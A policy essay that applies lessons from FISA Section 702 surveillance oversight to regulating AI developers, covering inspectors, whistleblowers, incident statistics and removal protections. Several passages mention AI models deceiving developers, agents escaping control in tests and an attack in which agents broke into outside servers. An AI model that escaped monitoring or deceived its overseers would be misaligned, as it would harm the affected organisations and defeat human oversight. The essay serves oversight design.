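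The lesson that overseers need technical experts on staff carries over to AI. In 2008, the surveillance court's judges had to rule on a technical system and had nobody who knew what to ask. An engineer on the court's staff might have asked how the equipment handled an email inbox. California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly prepares for fires, floods and earthquakes, is at a similar disadvantage when it reads a risk assessment from OpenAI. Technical expertise matters more for AI because an overseer has to judge what a model can do as well as whether its developer followed a rule.

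Bates got a good answer without engineers of his own, but he only knew to ask after the government had raised the problem, so a persistent judge may not be enough. An overseer could hire outside assessors when it needs them, which would be cheaper than keeping staff, but it would still need somebody who can tell a good assessment from a bad one. Conflicts of interest among people who have worked for developers are a good reason to restrict their shareholdings, but not to avoid hiring them.

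### Put an opposing advocate in closed proceedings

For most of its history the FISA court heard only the government. Since 2024 it has had to appoint at least one outside adviser, or amicus, whenever it reviews the procedures for Section 702, unless it finds that doing so would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. In 2025 the amici warned that new surveillance of drug traffickers would expose more information about Americans when the NSA helped vet foreign travellers. The court addressed the problem, and the government agreed to pass on less of that information.

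This protection can keep useful information from officials. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) asks whether border officials should be denied the name of an American whom intelligence files link to both a traveller and drug smuggling.

An advocate needs a decision to argue about, and the original failure depended on a body that made binding decisions in private after hearing only one side. California's office makes no such decisions, and both sides have lawyers in the state's lawsuit. But if a legislature let an overseer approve a safeguard or halt an experiment in private, the overseer would hear from the developer's engineers but not from the people at risk. The lesson would then apply, though the advocate would argue for the public instead of for people under surveillance.

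Such an advocate would have only the evidence the developer supplied, which is a fair reason to doubt how much one could achieve. But the FISA amici likewise have only what the government supplies, and in 2025 they found a problem by reading the government's proposal closely.

### Publish how rules are interpreted

In March 2026 the FISA court approved another year of surveillance under Section 702 but objected to search filters that let analysts read Americans' messages without the required approvals or records. Congress then voted several times on renewing the law while the ruling was secret. The government's published policy is to review such rulings for release within 180 days, which ended on 13 September. Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*, a repost of a WIRED story, reports that the ruling was still secret in October and that two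 senators had demanded an explanation.

Developers also interpret vague rules in private. Under SB 53, a developer must report that a model deceived it only if the deception shows a "materially" higher catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether it does, and if it decides the answer is no, the state may never learn that it made that judgment.

The cause is therefore present, but declassification would not help, because no judge has written an opinion that officials could release. Legislators could require each developer to send the regulator a written interpretation of the reporting rules, and the regulator would publish the interpretations it accepts and those it rejects. The US Internal Revenue Service similarly publishes its rulings on individual taxpayers' questions with the names removed.

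Published interpretations of a rule could teach companies how to narrowly avoid it, though large developers can already pay lawyers to find the gaps. Publication would also show legislators where the rule needs changing.

### Protect insiders who report

Snowden has said that the whistleblower protections of 2013 did not cover contractors like him. Congress extended protection from reprisals to the intelligence agencies' contractors in January 2018, more than four years after his disclosures. He might have gone to the press even with that protection, since the House intelligence committee found no evidence that he had tried the official channels, a finding he disputes.

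Still, the same failure can happen wherever people know something that the overseer doesn't and their employer can punish them for reporting it. Both conditions hold at AI companies, but the remedy has to change because the punishment is different. Protection from prosecution would do little for an engineer who mainly fears losing unvested shares, so the law should provide for back pay and damages. It should also cover contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out, and warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken.

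One argument against stronger whistleblower protection is that AI staff already speak out with little risk of prison, although their public letters have not described particular tests. Like any whistleblower law, stronger protection could also encourage complaints from people with a grudge, but an inspector with access to the records could usually resolve those quickly.

### Require public statistics

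The FBI's published count of searches for Americans' messages fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. PCLOB's staff took the drop as a sign that new rules were deterring unnecessary searches. But the counts before 2025 left out searches made with a filter, which the FBI did not yet record as searches. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Congress that the bureau's searches were over 99% compliant. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* objects that the audits behind such claims had missed searches made with filters.

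Lawyers disagreed for years about what a search is, and AI overseers will have more trouble defining "losing control" of an agent. The July attack could count as one incident, or as one for each agent that took part or each server they entered. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control also means little without the number of test runs. Eighty would be one in 125 if there were 10,000 runs, but one in 125,000 if there were 10 million.

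A bare count of escapes could make a company look worse as it improves. Suppose agents escape 100 times in a year and the company's monitoring catches half, so it reports 50 escapes. The next year agents escape 60 times and the monitoring catches 90% of them, so it reports 54. The published count rises, although the company has become safer and its reports more complete.

This is a good argument against publishing a league table of incidents now. It doesn't defeat the lesson, because legislators know as little about the scale of escapes as they did about the scale of surveillance. They could start with events that are easier to define:

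- test runs with safeguards switched off;
- serious monitoring alerts, and how long the company took to respond;
- outside organisations that the company notified of a break-in.

Developers should publish the total number of runs and what share of them they monitored beside these figures.

### Make powers expire

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date so that the government would have to justify renewing it. When the date arrived in April 2026, Republicans who wanted more privacy protection helped defeat extensions of five years and 18 months. Congress passed two short extensions instead, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). The House voted to renew the law until 2029, but its bill also banned a government digital currency, and the Senate refused to take it up.

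On 11 June the House voted 218 to 198 against extending the surveillance law again, this time for three weeks (Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter, explains that Democrats had refused to support any extension while Bill Pulte, a housing official close to President Trump, was acting director of national intelligence. Nineteen Republicans also voted no because the bill did not require warrants. The law lapsed the next day.

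Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. Orders made before the lapse stay in force until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), and the FISA court had approved a year of collection in March. Communications companies still have to help, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected.

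That approval ends on 17 March 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target. Congress does not appear to have renewed the law by early December. Some of its supporters want to add a renewal to the yearly defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). More than two dozen groups oppose this (Common Dreams, *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*). Negotiators were still working on the bill on 2 December.

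The lesson about expiry dates does not carry over to duties on developers. The expiry date has worked, though slowly, because the agencies will lose a power if Congress does nothing. A safety rule like SB 53 imposes a duty, so its expiry would free developers from that duty.

An expiring safety law would also be easier to end than a permanent one. Repealing a permanent federal law takes a majority in both houses and usually the president's signature, but opponents can stop a renewal by blocking it in one house. The June vote shows that legislators may let a law lapse over an unrelated matter such as an appointment.

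People who want AI rules to expire reasonably worry that a rule written in 2026 may make little sense by 2030. A legislature can address this by requiring a review by a fixed date while keeping the rule in force, as California does for its definition of a frontier model.

Expiry dates still suit the government's powers over developers, such as emergency orders to switch off a model. They also suit exemptions, because a developer that wants to keep one should have to explain why.

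### Guard overseers against vacancies and removal

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has five seats and needs three members to conduct oversight business. After Trump removed its Democrats in January 2025, only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained. The Board's staff still published a report on Section 702 in April 2026, under a policy the Board had adopted while it had a quorum. A critic called it a "BethCLOB report" in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

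Two of the dismissed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. Judge Walton, who had restricted the NSA's phone-records searches in 2009, ruled for them in May 2025. The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals suspended his ruling that July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law, the judges reasoned that only an explicit limit in the statute could protect the members from removal, and the statute had none.

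The appeal then waited for the Supreme Court to decide *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that the president could fire her without cause, ending a protection that dated from 1935, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) quotes the one exception the Court left, for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

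LeBlanc and Felten may fit that exception, because the Board investigates and advises but cannot give orders. At a hearing in November, their lawyer argued that Congress had shown it wanted the Board to be independent by moving it out of the president's executive office and deleting a key clause from the Board's statute (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*).

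This failure can occur only when someone who prefers weaker oversight can remove the overseers. The president runs the intelligence agencies, so he has an obvious motive to weaken their oversight. He does not run OpenAI, but his administration buys from developers, wants America to stay ahead in AI and is fighting Anthropic in court. He can now dismiss the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating both companies.

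The lesson still applies, but after *Slaughter* Congress can no longer use the most obvious remedy, a law against firing the overseer without cause. A federal regulator that could halt an experiment would be using executive power, so the president could probably fire its head for any reason. Congress could still let staff inspect and publish without a quorum, let members serve until their successors arrive, and have inspectors report directly to its committees. States have more freedom because the ruling concerns the president's powers. Californians elect their attorney general, so neither Trump nor the governor can dismiss him.

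Chief Justice John Roberts argued that officials who use the president's power are accountable to voters only if the president can remove them. He has a point, because if developers captured a regulator whom nobody could fire, the public would have no way to replace it. The April report also slightly weakens the case for protecting overseers from removal, since The Volokh Conspiracy praised its detail and much of what the public knows about the amici comes from it. But readers cannot tell what three more members would have added or disputed.

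### Give individuals notice and a tribunal

Amnesty International's American branch lost *Clapper* because it could not show that the government was likely to intercept its communications. But in Britain, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal found in 2015 that GCHQ had kept some of Amnesty's emails for longer than its rules allowed. The Tribunal at first mistakenly named an Egyptian human rights group instead of Amnesty, and took nine days to correct this.

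A surveillance tribunal is useful when an organisation has harmed a particular person who doesn't know it, and ordinary courts would turn that person away. A future AI catastrophe has no victims yet who could complain. A family harmed by a chatbot usually knows about it, and an ordinary court can hear the case. An organisation may not know that AI agents have broken into its systems, but it can sue in an ordinary court once the developer tells it. It is therefore worth requiring developers to notify organisations of break-ins, but these cases don't call for a special tribunal.

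A tribunal would have some advantages over a court. Lawsuits are expensive and arbitration clauses keep many users out of court, whereas the British Tribunal charges nothing and does not require a lawyer, which might help someone whose medical records an AI agent copied. But a consumer regulator could also handle complaints for free, without secret hearings. The main case for a tribunal is classified work, where government secrecy could leave victims with nowhere else to complain.

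### Require approval for each target

FISA judges approved four applications to wiretap Carter Page in 2016 and 2017. An inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in them, and an FBI lawyer pleaded guilty to altering an email. Locke Step argues that this supports individual approval, because the inspector general could check sworn applications line by line. This is a good point, although the judges had missed the errors.

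Approving each target individually also becomes impractical when there are too many targets. Section 702 had nearly 350,000 targets a year, or about 1,400 for each working day. The FISA court has 11 judges, so each would have to rule on about 127 applications a day.

The lesson that a judge should approve surveillance targets does not carry over to AI, mainly because there would be no target to approve. Training a model isn't aimed at anyone, and neither is testing whether it could help to make a weapon.

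In a cyber test, the agents try to break into particular computers, so a developer could seek approval for each one. But OpenAI's staff did not choose Hugging Face as a target, so a list of approved targets would have helped only if the network had blocked everything else.

The sworn application is still worth borrowing because it gives inspectors something to check. Before a test with safeguards disabled, the engineer in charge could sign a statement of which safeguards are disabled, why, and how the test is isolated from the internet. An inspector could later compare the statement with the logs.

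### What to adopt first on a small budget

A designer who cannot adopt all seven surviving lessons should begin with a legal right to see developers' original records. Inspectors need this right to check anything else they learn, and it is easy to write into a law.

Most of the money should then go to technical staff who can read the records. With $3 million a year, an overseer could employ ten people at $300,000 each, or two for each of five developers. They would have to work from samples. A random sample of 60 test runs would have about a 95% chance of including a violation if 5% of the developer's runs broke a rule, but less than a 1% chance if only one run in 10,000 did.

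Protection for insiders should come next, because an employee may know about that one run. An office without a right to the records, or without staff who understood them, could do little with a tip except ask the company whether it was true. One could still argue for putting protection first, because it takes few resources.

Safeguards against vacancies and removal are fourth in importance, but they should go into the original law because legislators will agree on them more easily before the overseer has angered a president or a large company.

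Published interpretations can start when developers send in their first questions, and a lawyer could probably prepare most of them in a few days. Statistics should wait until inspectors have studied the logs for perhaps a year and know which events they can count the same way at every company. A poor measure would be hard to drop, because changing it would make earlier years impossible to compare with later ones.

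The advocate can be added last, because an overseer doesn't need one until it makes binding decisions in private. If a legislature lets its overseer halt experiments from the start, it should also fund an advocate from the start, even if that means hiring one fewer inspector.
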